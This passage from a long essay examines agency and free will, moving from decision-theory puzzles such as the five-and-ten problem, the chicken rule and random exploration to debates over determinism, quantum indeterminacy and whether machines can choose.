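4. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half of *P* is true too, because its "if" clause is false.
5. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true.
6. The agent's own logic can carry out steps 1 to 5. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove *P*.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

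Every step of the agent's reasoning is valid. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, and the proof holds only because the agent takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Further reasoning won't expose the mistake, because everything the agent has proved is true.

The agent has enough influence to get $10, because replacing its action with "take the ten" and leaving the world's code unchanged would produce that amount. Its mistake is to treat a logical "if" as a description of what that replacement would do.

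*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, objects that the result depends on how the agent searches for proofs. *Embedded Agency* partly concedes this. An agent that tries short proofs first and acts on whatever it finds takes the ten, because the true payoffs can be proved from such simple code in a few steps. But if the world's code is much harder to follow, the spurious proof may be the shorter one. An agent also can't simply trust the shortest proof, because *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* constructs a case where a rule of this kind fails.

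Making the program slightly unsure of its hardware doesn't help much either. *Embedded Agency* describes a hypothetical robot that always takes the left path and knows that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects a damaged robot to do badly, so it concludes that going right is bad without having learned anything about the path on the right.

### Acting against a proof

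The first repair stops the agent from proving what it will do. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) warns that a program that does whatever a proof says it will do could end up taking any action, whether it found the proof itself or an adversary supplied it. The remedy, which decision theorists call the chicken rule, is to have the program act contrary to such proofs. Before it considers payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take the ten. If it finds one, it takes the ten immediately. Otherwise, it runs the same check for the five.

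A proof that triggered this rule would have a false conclusion, so if the agent's logic is sound, no such proof exists within the range of its search. This also rules out the spurious proof. The agent can easily prove from the world's code that taking the ten pays $10. If it could also prove that taking the ten pays $0, it could combine the two proofs to show that it does not take the ten. The rule excludes that combined proof, as long as the agent's search is long enough to cover it.

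The chicken rule is deterministic, and an outsider with a stronger logic can still prove what the agent will do. But the designer has to program the agent to take even a terrible action if it proves that it won't. An agent beside a cliff, for example, must jump if it proves that it won't jump. If its logic is sound, it will never find such a proof, but a bug in its proof checker could make it accept a false one and jump to its death.

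### Exploring at random

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a similar problem with division. The probability of a payoff given that it takes the ten is

P(payoff | takes ten) = P(payoff and takes ten) ÷ P(takes ten).

If the agent is certain that it will take the five, this is 0 ÷ 0, and the formula says nothing about the ten.

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) shows that a wrong estimate can last forever. His agent gets its probabilities from a simulated market in which traders bet on mathematical statements. If a very rich trader bets that the agent would get little by taking the ten, the bet moves the price and the agent takes the five. The bet is void unless the agent takes the ten, so the trader loses nothing, and the same thing can happen in every later round.

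Exploration makes the agent take each action with at least some small probability, usually written ε (epsilon). Because every action then has a positive probability, the division is always defined. The agent also sometimes takes the ten and sees what it pays, so the misleading trader loses money. Garrabrant's agent then learns to take the ten except when it explores.

Pseudo-random numbers are enough for this, and Garrabrant's agent uses them. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore, because otherwise it might treat exploratory rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about the others. *Embedded Agency* suggests that an agent could do without even pseudo-random numbers by taking a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. This works like the chicken rule, except that near-certainty about an action triggers the change instead of a proof.

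The harm from occasional random choices depends on how bad the worst option is. An agent that takes $5 instead of $10 once in a hundred rounds loses an average of 5 cents per round. A creature with a 1 per cent chance of stepping towards the cliff at each decision has about a 63 per cent chance of going over within a hundred decisions.

### When an exploratory step misleads

Giving every action a positive probability guarantees that the agent has an estimate for each one, but an estimate based on rare random trials may not hold for a policy of taking that action. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer might accept an agent that steals only as a rare random experiment, but would be put off by a policy of stealing. An agent that learned about theft from its experiments would wrongly conclude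 that stealing was safe.

In Garrabrant's version with the two notes, the agent gets the note it takes, plus a much larger reward for being *predicted* to take the five. The predictor knows the agent's habits but can't tell when the agent will explore. Suppose that reward is $100 times the predicted probability, and the agent explores 1 per cent of the time.

| Agent's habit | Total when it takes the five | Total when it takes the ten | Average |
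|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the five 99% of the time | $104 | $109 | $104.05 |
| Takes the ten 99% of the time | $6 | $11 | $10.95 |

In both rows the ten pays $5 more, so the agent learns to prefer it and ends up with about $11 a round instead of $104. The predictor responds to the agent's habit, and randomness separates each exploratory act from that habit. Drug trials randomize to get this kind of separation, but here it removes the connection that is worth most to the agent.

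There is an old dispute over whether the agent has made a mistake. In Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, a clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1 million if you were accurately predicted to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. You can take the opaque box or both. Many people would take both, since the contents can no longer change. Drescher would take only the opaque box, because people who do so find the million there. The absent-minded driver similarly had to decide whether to treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed.

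The formula for influence can describe both positions if we specify what the agent varies. If the prediction is held fixed, taking the ten is worth $5 more than taking the five. If the agent varies its habit, habitually taking the five is worth about $93 more. Random exploration measures only the first difference. An agent that can choose its habits needs to know the second, which is that large only because the predictor can foresee what the agent will usually do.

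### Leaving the agent out of its own model

People choosing between two banknotes normally picture the table and the notes and treat their own action as undecided, without proving theorems about themselves. This suggests a third repair, which is to evaluate actions in a model too coarse to include the agent's own workings, as the four-line program already does. McCarthy wrote that the results a decision-maker compares are "not full states of the world" but approximate situations. A model that leaves out the agent's code can't be used to prove which note the agent will take, so "suppose I take the ten" doesn't contradict anything in the model.

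*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, another forum post, proposes something close to this for agents that reason by proof. The agent would construct another agent for each action and reason about those agents instead of itself. In the five-and-ten problem, the constructed agent that takes the ten gets $10, which is the right answer.

A drawback is that somebody has to decide what the model leaves out. If the world also contains a predictor or a copy of the agent, replacing only the agent's action gives the same answer as random exploration, while replacing the prediction as well gives the other answer. Demski and Garrabrant say that cutting the world into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole is "most of the work". A designer does this from outside the world when she sets up the problem. Demski and Garrabrant don't think anyone yet understands how an agent should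 do it from inside, or how people do it.

Influence doesn't exist only in a model, because a model can be wrong about it. Anyone can replace an agent that takes the $5 with one that takes the $10 and check whether the new agent gets $10 or nothing. It gets $10, as the coarse model predicts and contrary to the spurious proof.

### No shortcut to a decision

Both the chicken rule and exploration depend on an agent's inability to foresee its own choice. Some writers have suggested that the feeling of freedom, or even freedom itself, comes from this inability. Stephen Wolfram argued in 2002 that many deterministic processes are computationally irreducible, meaning nobody can find out what they will do without working through essentially every step. Such processes allow no shortcut like the one astronomers use when they forecast a gas planet's path without tracking its molecules. Wolfram suspected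 that human behaviour is irreducible and that this is why the will appears free.

In 2012 the physicist Seth Lloyd supported a related claim with a short argument. Suppose a forecasting program could predict every decision program's choice, and always finished before the decision program did. Somebody could then write a decision program that runs the forecast on itself and does the opposite, making the forecast wrong. So a method that is right about every decision program must sometimes take longer than the decision itself. This contrary program is deterministic and closely related to the chicken rule.

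Lloyd's result is about methods that have to work for every program, so it doesn't show that any particular agent is hard to predict. A child could predict the creature beside the cliff, and Maoz and colleagues could predict easy charity choices from a list of ratings. If freedom required the absence of such shortcuts, people would be least free when their reasons were clearest. Cryptographers also design pseudo-random generators to resist shortcuts, but few people would say that a generator chooses its digits. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord made a more general objection to Wolfram, that a will may appear free without being free.

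### John the cook

Krumm and Müller proposed a test that doesn't depend on speed in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (2021) and revised it in *Free Agency and Determinism* (2023). In their example, a cook named John can make thousands of breakfasts. One morning he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The night before, scientists had scanned him and his apartment and locked a computer in a safe to simulate what he would do, and the simulation predicts the omelette.

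Krumm and Müller argue that it matters whether the computer had to include some counterpart of John's thoughts about his wife, but not whether it finishes before breakfast or a year later. If an unrelated method could have predicted the omelette, John might worry that those thoughts were irrelevant. But if every successful simulation must reproduce them, the computer can predict his choice only by containing a second copy of whatever made it. Krumm and Müller call this property computational sourcehood.

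Krumm and Müller conjecture that many processes have this property, but they have not managed to state the conjecture precisely. Not every program can have it, since a program that computes a huge prime number and then outputs nothing is easy to imitate by outputting nothing. It is also hard to define what counts as containing a copy. Ordinary simulators store the simulated program's state where a simple procedure can read it, but Krumm and Müller describe a simulator that encrypts most of that state, so no simple procedure could find the copy. They also describe a machine that only counts its own steps, paired with a reading procedure that does the entire simulation itself. Under a loose definition, this counter would contain a copy of John. Their latest proposal requires similar states of the original to correspond to similar states of the simulator, but they have no general definition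 of "similar".

Computational sourcehood is more relevant to real agency than irreducibility is, because it concerns what produces a decision rather than how long it takes to forecast one. But it seems too strict. Someone could replace the creature's four lines with a stored table of moves for every pair of payoffs in a limited range. The table would reproduce the creature's behaviour without comparing anything, yet the original creature would still have gone right because it compared the payoffs. Similarly, what another machine would need to imitate John doesn't determine what led him to act.

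A more direct test is to change the reason and see whether the choice changes. If John would have made something else had he not thought of his wife that morning, then the thought influenced his choice of an omelette, whatever the computer in the safe contained. Incompatibilists can accept this and still deny that John was free, because the past determined the thought too.

Two more recent preprints disagree about what computational difficulty can show about agency. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025), by Azadi, claims to prove that an autonomous system must be undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can work out everything it will do. Yet it calls sourcehood in artificial systems only a simulation of agency, which it assumes in a definition rather than derives. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) distinguishes how hard a choice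 is to predict from whether earlier causes determine it, and does not infer agency from difficulty. The second approach is more convincing, because difficulty and determination can vary independently. The cliff creature's move would still be determined if its code took a century to run, and shortening the decay switch's program to one line would leave the switch undetermined.

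## The recent case that agents need indeterminism, and the replies, 2012 to 2026

Most incompatibilists say that determinism would rule out free choice or moral responsibility. Helen Steward goes further in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), arguing that determinism would rule out action altogether, because it would leave agents nothing to settle.

The argument depends on what "settle" means. Past events settle a matter if they leave only one possible outcome. A person can also settle a matter in the sense that the outcome depends on what she does. If a deterministic chess program is certain to beat a deterministic opponent, the past has settled the result in the first sense before the game begins. The program still settles it in the second sense, move by move, because worse moves would have lost. Steward needs agents to settle matters that the past has left open, and she supports this with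 our ordinary idea of an animal as something that moves itself. But people who learned that physics was deterministic would probably still say that spiders catch flies, which suggests that the ordinary idea has more to do with outcomes depending on what the animal does.

### Uncertainty without odds

Other defenders of an open future have relied more on physics. As early as 1932, the 19-year-old Alan Turing wrote to a dead friend's mother that the will probably controls atoms in a small part of the brain, and that the rest of the body amplifies their movements. In 2013 Aaronson returned to this idea in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, but he rejected ordinary chance as a source of freedom. Physicists can give accurate odds for the decay of a radioactive atom, and he thinks a system with known odds is as mechanical as a clock. Economists call uncertainty Knightian when nobody can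 give reliable odds. Aaronson asks whether brains might be unpredictable in this stronger way, even to an observer who has unlimited technology but wants to keep the brain alive.

Only a law of physics could guarantee this, because future scanners might overcome any practical obstacle. The best candidate is the no-cloning theorem, under which no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The theorem holds because a quantum process acts separately on each part of a superposition. A device that copies 0 and 1 correctly turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11, so it must turn the superposition "0 plus 1" into "00 plus 11". But two independent copies of "0 plus 1" would be "00 plus 01 plus 10 plus 11", which is a different state.

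Aaronson calls a quantum bit a "freebit" if even the best possible description of it involves Knightian uncertainty. Its history would have to go back to the start of the universe without passing through any large object that an observer could have examined to learn the odds. Laser light doesn't qualify, because an observer could examine the laser. The microwave radiation left over from the early universe comes closer. One of its photons might shift a few molecules near an ion channel in a neuron, and chaos might amplify the change until the person made a different decision.

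He claims only that the picture is coherent and that evidence could refute it, and says he remains sceptical of the whole picture. The microwave photons date from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so something else would have had to carry the uncertainty until then. A person shielded from the radiation at the bottom of a mine would also seem to lose her freedom. A photon that had other large-scale effects wouldn't help, since a predictor could measure those effects instead.

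The stranger part of the proposal comes from the philosopher Carl Hoefer. The basic equations of physics work equally well in both directions of time, so one could say that today's decision explains the photon's earlier state, instead of the reverse. Aaronson allows this only for microscopic facts that have left no large-scale trace, so no decision today could have prevented the extinction of the dinosaurs. Like Drescher's claim about his raised hand, this casts doubt on the consequence argument's premise that nobody has a choice about the distant past. But it does so by redescribing events, and a critic can accept the same equations and keep the usual order of explanation.

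Aaronson considers one objection especially serious. In it, a deterministic AI program converses as well as a person and uses the movements of a gerbil in a box to choose between replies that seem equally good. If nobody can assign probabilities to the gerbil's movements, the same is true of the program's replies. Disconnecting the box would remove the program's "freedom" but leave it just as intelligent. Aaronson answers that it may be impossible to remove the brain's source of uncertainty without damaging thought, and that neuroscience will have to find out whether it is.

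Even if Aaronson is right about brains, the gerbil adds nothing to the program's influence, because a reply has the same effect on its reader however the program broke the tie. His proposal is about whether anyone could predict a person. He considers unpredictability necessary but not sufficient for free will, and the predictable charity choices described earlier show that influence doesn't require it.

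### Noise as room for the organism

Defenders of a more biological view think ordinary noise is enough. George Ellis, a mathematician and cosmologist, argued in 2020 that random molecular motion in cells gives higher-level processes a range of outcomes to select from. Kevin Mitchell argued in *Free Agents* (2023) that low-level physics leaves open what an organism will do, so how the organism is organized can help settle it. In *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025), Potter, Ellis and Mitchell combined these ideas into the most detailed recent case against determinism, which has six main steps.

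1. The results of quantum events are undetermined.
2. No good argument shows that this indeterminacy stays microscopic.
3. A finite region can hold only finite information, so physical quantities have only finitely precise values.
4. Chaotic systems, including brains, amplify whatever their present state leaves imprecise.
5. So the present state of a brain and the laws of physics allow many different futures.
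6. This leaves room for the whole organism to control which of them happens.

Potter and colleagues think the present is slightly indefinite everywhere and all the time. They reject the view, common to many libertarians, that the brain runs deterministically until a quantum event occasionally pushes it onto another path. On their view, the future is more like a photograph that gets blurrier towards the edge than a set of forking paths.

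### What Bell's theorem excludes

Step 1 follows the standard view that measurement gives random results. Some physicists have proposed hidden variables, facts missing from the standard theory that determine each result in advance. Potter and colleagues reply that John Bell's theorem of 1964 seems to rule these out, but it rules out only some of them, as a simple game shows.

Ann and Bob cannot communicate. A referee asks each of them a question, 0 or 1, chosen at random, and each answers 0 or 1. They win if their answers match, unless both questions are 1, when they win if their answers differ. Suppose they have fixed all their answers in advance. To win every time, Ann's answer to question 0 must match both of Bob's answers, so Bob's two answers must be the same. But Ann's answer to question 1 must match one of Bob's answers and differ from the other, which is impossible. Fixed answers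 therefore win in at most three of the four cases, or 75 per cent of the time. Shared random numbers don't help, because they only let Ann and Bob switch between sets of fixed answers.

If Ann and Bob each measure one of a pair of suitably prepared quantum particles and use the result as their answer, they can win about 85 per cent of the time. Experiments have repeatedly confirmed correlations that beat the 75 per cent limit. So the particles can't just carry separate instructions, each unaffected by what happens to the other particle. But the outcomes could still be deterministic if Bob's particle responded instantly to Ann's measurement. David Bohm's theory includes such influences and predicts the same 85 per cent.

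The theorem also assumes that the referee's questions are independent of the particles' earlier states and that each measurement has a single result. Many-worlds interpretations reject the second assumption. Potter and colleagues object that these interpretations fail to explain why we experience only one result. Supporters would say that each later version of the observer can see only one.

Potter and colleagues also cite zero-point energy, which a system keeps even at absolute zero, as evidence that particles never have exact positions and momenta at the same time. But physicists derive this energy from equations that Bohm's theory and many-worlds interpretations share with the standard view, so it doesn't favour any of them. Many physicists reject determinism, and they may be right, but step 1 is an interpretation of quantum mechanics, not an experimental result.

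### Arguments that quantum chance stays small

Step 2 is better supported. Potter and colleagues use the name "Las Vegas arguments" for arguments that what happens at the quantum scale stays there. One is that classical physics, which covers large objects, has been shown to be deterministic. In reply, they cite the historian Marij van Strien, who found that nineteenth-century physicists treated determinism as an expectation or a working assumption, never as an established result. The success of deterministic physics with the planets was also a poor guide to other systems, because planetary orbits are unusually regular.

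Another argument relies on decoherence, which ends superpositions but, on the standard view, still leaves the outcome to chance. A third argument is that small random events average out. They do in a gas, whose temperature stays steady while its molecules move about, and Daniel Dennett imagined a robot built to damp out noise similarly. Potter and colleagues accept such cases but note that brains may be different.

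Nobody has proved, then, that brains are insulated from quantum chance. Potter and colleagues recognize that this lack of proof isn't evidence that brains are exposed to it. The positive case rests on steps 3 and 4.

### A world with finitely many digits

The physicists Flavio Del Santo and Nicolas Gisin developed step 3 into an argument against determinism in classical physics. A typical real number has infinitely many digits with no pattern, so it contains infinite information. Physicists have good reason to think that a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information. Del Santo and Gisin conclude that a particle's position cannot be a real number with all its digits already fixed, and that the digits past some point do not yet have definite values.

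In the chaotic baker's system from the section on behaviour, each reading reveals one more binary digit of the starting position. If only 50 digits exist at the start, they fix the first 50 readings. Nothing fixes the 51st, so new digits have to come into existence by chance.

But finite information does not imply indeterminism. The toy number generator in the first section has sixteen possible states, so its state contains only four bits, yet each state has exactly one successor. A whole world could work the same way. Potter and colleagues accept that a computer simulation of the weather, which stores each number with a fixed number of digits, can give the same result on every run. Their conclusion follows only if nature obeys rules for continuous quantities but lacks some of the digits those rules need.

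They make a similar mistake when they argue that the early universe was too small to have held the information needed to predict the invention of the iPhone. A short program with a short seed can generate an enormous and intricate history and determine every detail of it, so the length of a history does not show how much information is needed to specify it.

Potter and colleagues also argue that the universe gains new possible states as it expands. Aaronson reports that Sean Carroll and Roger Penrose found severe problems with a version of this idea. If the number of possible states grows, physics is no longer reversible, and reversibility is a central feature of quantum mechanics. Potter and colleagues would accept the loss of reversibility, because they think it already fails whenever a quantum event has a definite result. So the argument from expansion can't persuade anyone who doesn't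 already accept step 1.

The limit on information may also not limit precision. Measuring a single quantum bit gives at most one bit of information, yet physicists describe its state with numbers that can vary continuously. Del Santo and Gisin presented their view as an alternative interpretation of classical physics. If it makes the same predictions as the usual interpretation, no observation could show which is right. Suppes reached much the same conclusion about determinism in general.

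### From imprecise states to open decisions

If physical states are imprecise for either reason, chaos would eventually make the imprecision matter. Potter and colleagues cite simulations in which the later motion of three black holes depends on differences smaller than the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, which many physicists regard as the smallest meaningful distance. Small errors also grow in the Solar System, but far more slowly. If they grow by a factor of e every five million years, an error of one Planck length takes about 530 million years to reach the distance between the Earth and the Sun.

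Potter and colleagues also describe the brain as chaotic, and even turbulent, but the evidence for chaos across a whole healthy brain is weaker than this suggests. A more serious problem for their argument is that they concede there is little evidence that single quantum events can generally change whether a neuron fires. They also find no evidence that decisions in mammals generally depend on a single neuron firing once. They write that neural systems are often largely insensitive to such details.

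This concession makes their view more plausible than one on which every free choice needs its own well-placed quantum event. It also weakens the link between steps 4 and 5. If we could replay the moment when someone chooses between a charity she admires and one she dislikes, different neurons might fire in every replay while she picks the same charity each time. Her decision would then not be open, even though the detailed future of her brain would be. Chaos among neurons can show that decisions are open only if some of the neural differences affect decisions despite whatever makes the brain insensitive to single spikes. That is most likely when a person is nearly undecided, which is also when the luck objection is strongest.

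### Whether control needs slack

Because Potter and colleagues think physics already provides openness, they want philosophers to ask "where does the control come from?" instead of "where does the freedom come from?" The question about control is a good one whether or not determinism is true. Suppose an organism signals its intention to a muscle along several noisy pathways. Each pathway independently reverses the command 10 per cent of the time, and the majority signal determines what the muscle does.

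| Pathways | Chance that the act matches the intention | Influence of intention on act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.944 |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The parts are equally unreliable in every row, and the organism gains control from how they are arranged. To this extent the table supports Potter and colleagues. But the arrangement works by making the act depend more tightly on the intention, which leaves less to chance. If the pathways were noiseless, a single one would be enough and the influence would be 1.

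They make the stronger claim that low-level indeterminacy is what allows control to emerge. They argue that if the laws governing particles fixed everything, the organization of the whole could make no difference to what happens. This doesn't follow. If the thermostat's wires are connected in a different order, the same particles under the same deterministic laws will no longer heat the room. The arrangement makes a difference because it is part of the physical state on which the laws act. Descriptions of the particles and of the wiring are descriptions of one process, so the wiring can affect what happens even if the laws governing the particles fix everything.

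Even if physics left some slack, it is also hard to see how an organism could use it. Suppose quantum mechanics gives a 70 per cent chance that a hand will move, given the complete state of the body, including its organization. If the organism then determines in some further way whether the hand moves, hands in that state must still move 70 per cent of the time over many cases, or the organism is overriding quantum mechanics. Potter and colleagues deny that organization changes the underlying laws. The philosopher Derk Pereboom makes a related argument against libertarians, that it would be a wild coincidence if free choices always happened to match the physical odds. Potter and colleagues could answer that the 70 per cent already includes the organism's contribution, because its organized state helps to produce that figure. That seems right, but a deterministic organism contributes to its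 acts in the same way, with a figure of 0 or 100 per cent.

### An answer to the luck objection, and a reply

Potter and Mitchell responded to the luck objection in a companion paper, which is also a chapter of Potter's doctoral thesis, *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (2025). Potter distinguishes several forms of the objection. In one, an undetermined choice is just the result of random events among particles. In another, the agent disappears, because nothing she does settles what she chooses. A contrastive form concerns why she chose one option rather than another. Potter argues that more than one action can be physically open to an agent who still has enough control to choose among them, so that her choice is neither predetermined nor a matter of luck.

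Potter and Mitchell's main idea is that if noise is everywhere, an orderly decision is an achievement. This reverses the usual worry of critics, who imagine chance disrupting an orderly decision. In Potter and Mitchell's view, the organism has to work to bring about what it wants when so many other things could happen. It does this over years, as it develops reasons to guide it, and from moment to moment as it acts.

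*The Disutility of Indeterminism* grants that evolved organisms have real causal powers of this kind. It replies that indeterminism contributes nothing to those powers, since on Potter and Mitchell's own account organisms must constrain microscopic chance before they can control anything. It also questions why anyone would want the ability to choose against what their character, desires and deliberation support, since that ability would separate them from their own choice.

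The essay overstates its case in saying that controlling a choice means making it inevitable. Someone whose hand moves as she intends 99 times in 100 has a lot of control over it. But the essay's argument needs only the weaker claim that she would have at least as much control if her hand moved as she intended every time, and Potter and Mitchell's picture of organisms that struggle against noise supports this. Their answer shows that an undetermined choice can still belong to the person who makes it, as Anscombe's view of causes had suggested, but not that it belongs to her *because* it is undetermined.

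### Sapolsky's history and Mitchell's judge

Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist at Stanford, concluded the opposite in his 2023 book *Determined*. Mitchell (2025), in *Undetermined*, reports that Sapolsky seems to accept quantum indeterminism but expects its effects to disappear before they reach behaviour. Sapolsky traces each act to the person's present state, and that state to genes, the womb, childhood and later experience, none of which the person chose. He concludes that people have "no shred of agency".

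Mitchell accepts all these influences but denies that together they fix what a person does. His main example is a country that tries to replace its judges with a "Justice Algorithm", which works out every sentence from the constitution, the statutes and past cases. He argues that this would fail because the importance of each fact depends on the others, and nobody could list all the combinations in advance. Like judges, people often have to work out what matters as they go, with limited time and information, and sometimes they have to pick one of several options that look equally good.

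This is a good argument against a brain that looks up its responses in a stored table, but not against determinism, because a deterministic program can look ahead instead, as McCarthy's game-playing program does. A chess program of that kind regularly reaches positions that nobody has listed. Similarly, a judge who weighs the facts of a new case may be doing something no rulebook could have specified, even if her verdict was already determined.

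Mitchell also says that thinking could be deterministic only if the underlying neural and physical processes were completely deterministic. Yet earlier in the same article he accepts that noisy parts could produce a fixed outcome under higher-level constraints. Digital computers do this routinely. How reliably brains do it is an empirical question, and the measured choices described earlier suggest that they do it well enough for Sapolsky's argument only when the decision is easy.

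Sapolsky and Mitchell disagree more deeply about character. Sapolsky holds that people never chose what made them who they are, and so aren't responsible for what they do as a result. Mitchell finds this circular because it assumes that people lacked freedom at every earlier moment to show that they lack it now. He adds that people learn self-control and can deliberately work on their own motives. Sapolsky could reply that a child must start with some motives she didn't choose, and that these shape how she later works on her motives.

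Neither argument supports denying all agency. Even if a woman's upbringing guaranteed that she would learn to control her temper, her self-control could still have saved her marriage, just as calling the doctor could save the patient's life. The history Sapolsky describes may bear on whether the woman deserves credit, and Mitchell suspects that this question is Sapolsky's real concern.

### Open options above deterministic physics

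Christian List, a philosopher and political scientist, thinks free will requires open alternatives but that physics is the wrong place to look for them. His view, which he calls compatibilist libertarianism, relies on the fact that many different arrangements of particles can amount to the same state of mind. For example, two possible arrangements, P1 and P2, could both make a woman thirsty and undecided between tea and coffee.

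| Physical state at noon | Psychological state at noon | A minute later |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Thirsty, undecided | Makes tea |
| P2 | Thirsty, undecided | Makes coffee |

Each physical state has only one possible future. But her psychological state at noon is compatible with her choosing either drink, so at the level of psychology both options are open to her. List therefore rejects the inference from "only one future is physically possible" to "only one action is possible for the agent".

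The baker's system has the same structure, because its deterministic motion looks random to an observer who sees it only coarsely. List has to show that the openness he describes is more than the observer's ignorance. He argues that we should accept as real whatever our best theories cannot do without. The best theories of human action come from psychology and decision theory, which, unlike physics, describe people as choosing among options.

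Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, accepts that a system can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at a higher one, but objects that List's argument doesn't address the traditional problem. Decision theory requires options to explain and predict what people do, but it isn't meant to determine when they deserve blame. The kind of possibility it requires may therefore not be enough to justify holding someone responsible. Wright also argues that physical details about an agent's body and its exact location can limit what she is able to do, so the two levels are less separate than List's argument requires.

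*No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) makes an objection closer to the consequence argument. The woman at noon is actually in state P1. If we hold that state and the laws of physics fixed, she can only make tea. To say that she could have made coffee, List must allow her physical past to have been different, as many older compatibilists do openly. The article claims that he has given up either the fixed past or the fixed laws without admitting or defending it. It makes the same charge against Scott Sehon, who explains actions by their purposes instead of their causes, and Ned Markosian, who treats agents themselves as causes.

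This criticism seems correct, because List's agent cannot do otherwise in the strict sense, with every condition the same. But List gives a reason for leaving some conditions out, which Knowles's view lacked. He can say that when we ask what a person could have done, we should hold fixed only the facts that a theory of action uses, which don't include the positions of her molecules. Incompatibilists will answer that which facts we should hold fixed depends on why we are asking.

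Many things that aren't agents are also open in this way. The description "the coin is in the air" is compatible with both heads and tails, even if the coin's exact motion determines how it will land. Unlike the coin, the woman compares tea with coffee, and she would compare them in the same way if psychology turned out to be as deterministic as physics.

### Why an agent cannot be purely quantum

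Comparing options has its own physical requirements, which limit how far quantum physics can be the basis of agency. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, assume that an agent must build a model of its surroundings, use the model to evaluate different actions, and reliably carry out the best one. These conditions exclude thermostats. The authors' example is someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. If walking is worth −5 in the rain and +5 in dry weather, and the chance of rain is 80 per cent, then walking is worth 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3 on average. She walks only if the bus is worth less than −3.

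To compare walking with taking the bus, she needs a copy of her model for each option. An ordinary computer can easily copy data, but the no-cloning theorem prevents a purely quantum system, one that never undergoes measurement or decoherence, from copying unknown states. Such a system could not even build the model, because that involves copying information from its surroundings.

Imperfect copies are possible, but they soon become poor. Physicists measure the quality of a copy by its fidelity, which is 1 for a perfect copy and averages 1/2 for a state picked at random. The best general method for making *M* equally good copies of a single quantum bit gives each a fidelity of

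(2*M* + 1)/(3*M*).

That is 0.83 for two copies and 0.70 for ten, and it falls towards 0.67 as the number of copies grows. An agent that considered more options would therefore have a worse model of each.

Even perfect copies would not solve the problem. The system could try a different action on each copy, but no process that acts separately on each part of a superposition can compare the results and reliably carry out the best action. Adlam and colleagues tested four small quantum circuits on 26 states of the environment. The circuits reached the desired state with an average fidelity of about two-thirds, whether their copies were perfect or imperfect.

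An agent therefore needs parts that behave classically, with stable states that it can read and copy. Adlam and colleagues say their account is neutral on whether the agent is deterministic. An agent might always choose the best option, or choose at random with better options more likely, as long as its modelling and selection aren't entirely random.

The result is still a problem for theories that place quantum chance inside deliberation. Robert Kane held that a torn person's effort to choose one option produces many small undetermined nudges along the way. Adlam and colleagues ask how this would work physically. If she is in a superposition of two intentions, it is unclear how she could stop to consider a third, because that would need a new copy of her model. A simpler theory could avoid the copying problem by having quantum chance act only after she had finished comparing her options.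 But chance would then add unpredictability from outside her deliberation, as the gerbil does for Aaronson's program.

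## Digital machines that act in the world: objections and evidence, 1950 to 2026

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replied that machines often took him by surprise. He thought people who denied that machines could surprise us were assuming that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. But a programmer can write every rule in a program and still have to run it to find out what the rules lead to.

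Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer a number they hadn't tried. He also described computers with a "random element", which follow instructions such as "throw a die and store the result". Some people said these machines had free will, a phrase Turing declined to use. He pointed out that an observer normally can't tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine that bases its choices on the digits of π looks much the same.

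Turing still thought it "probably wise" to put a random element in a machine that learns, because learning is a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. His example of a search was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Only 81 works. This example favours counting, since counting up from 51 reaches 81 on the 31st try, while picking at random, with repeats allowed, takes 149 tries on average. Turing argued that random picks do better when there are many solutions but a systematic search must first cross a long stretch without any. Random picks had the same advantage with Aaronson's strings, and pseudo-random numbers would provide it in both cases.

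### Chance inside a machine's memory

*On machine creativity and the notion of free will*, a 2011 paper by the physicist Hans Briegel, describes an artificial agent that chooses its actions by a random walk through its memory. The agent stores its experience as short "clips" of what it sensed and did. When it senses something, a related clip becomes active and activates a neighbouring clip at random, with stronger links more likely to be followed. The walk continues until it reaches a clip that triggers a movement. If the movement is rewarded, the links that led to it grow stronger. The agent can also combine parts of clips into episodes that never happened, so it can try out an action in memory before it acts.

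Suppose a robot sees a ball, and its clip of the ball has links of strength 1 to "step left" and "step right". It steps each way half the time. If each reward adds 1 to the strength of a link, the robot goes left two-thirds of the time after one rewarded step to the left, and three-quarters after two.

Briegel agrees that random action is not free action. He writes that replacing a fixed program with a random one only makes the agent the slave of a random program. He thinks chance is useful when it produces variations on what the agent has already learned, much as William James thought it supplied ideas for the will to select from. But Briegel also wants the chance to be quantum, as a matter of principle, because otherwise the agent's past would still fix everything it did. He grants that the source of the noise usually makes no practical difference. With a pseudo-random generator, the robot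 would step left just as often, learn at the same rate and come up with the same kinds of new episode. The only difference with quantum chance would be that nothing in the past, including a seed, had fixed the path of the walk. The luck objection applies here as it does to any undetermined choice.

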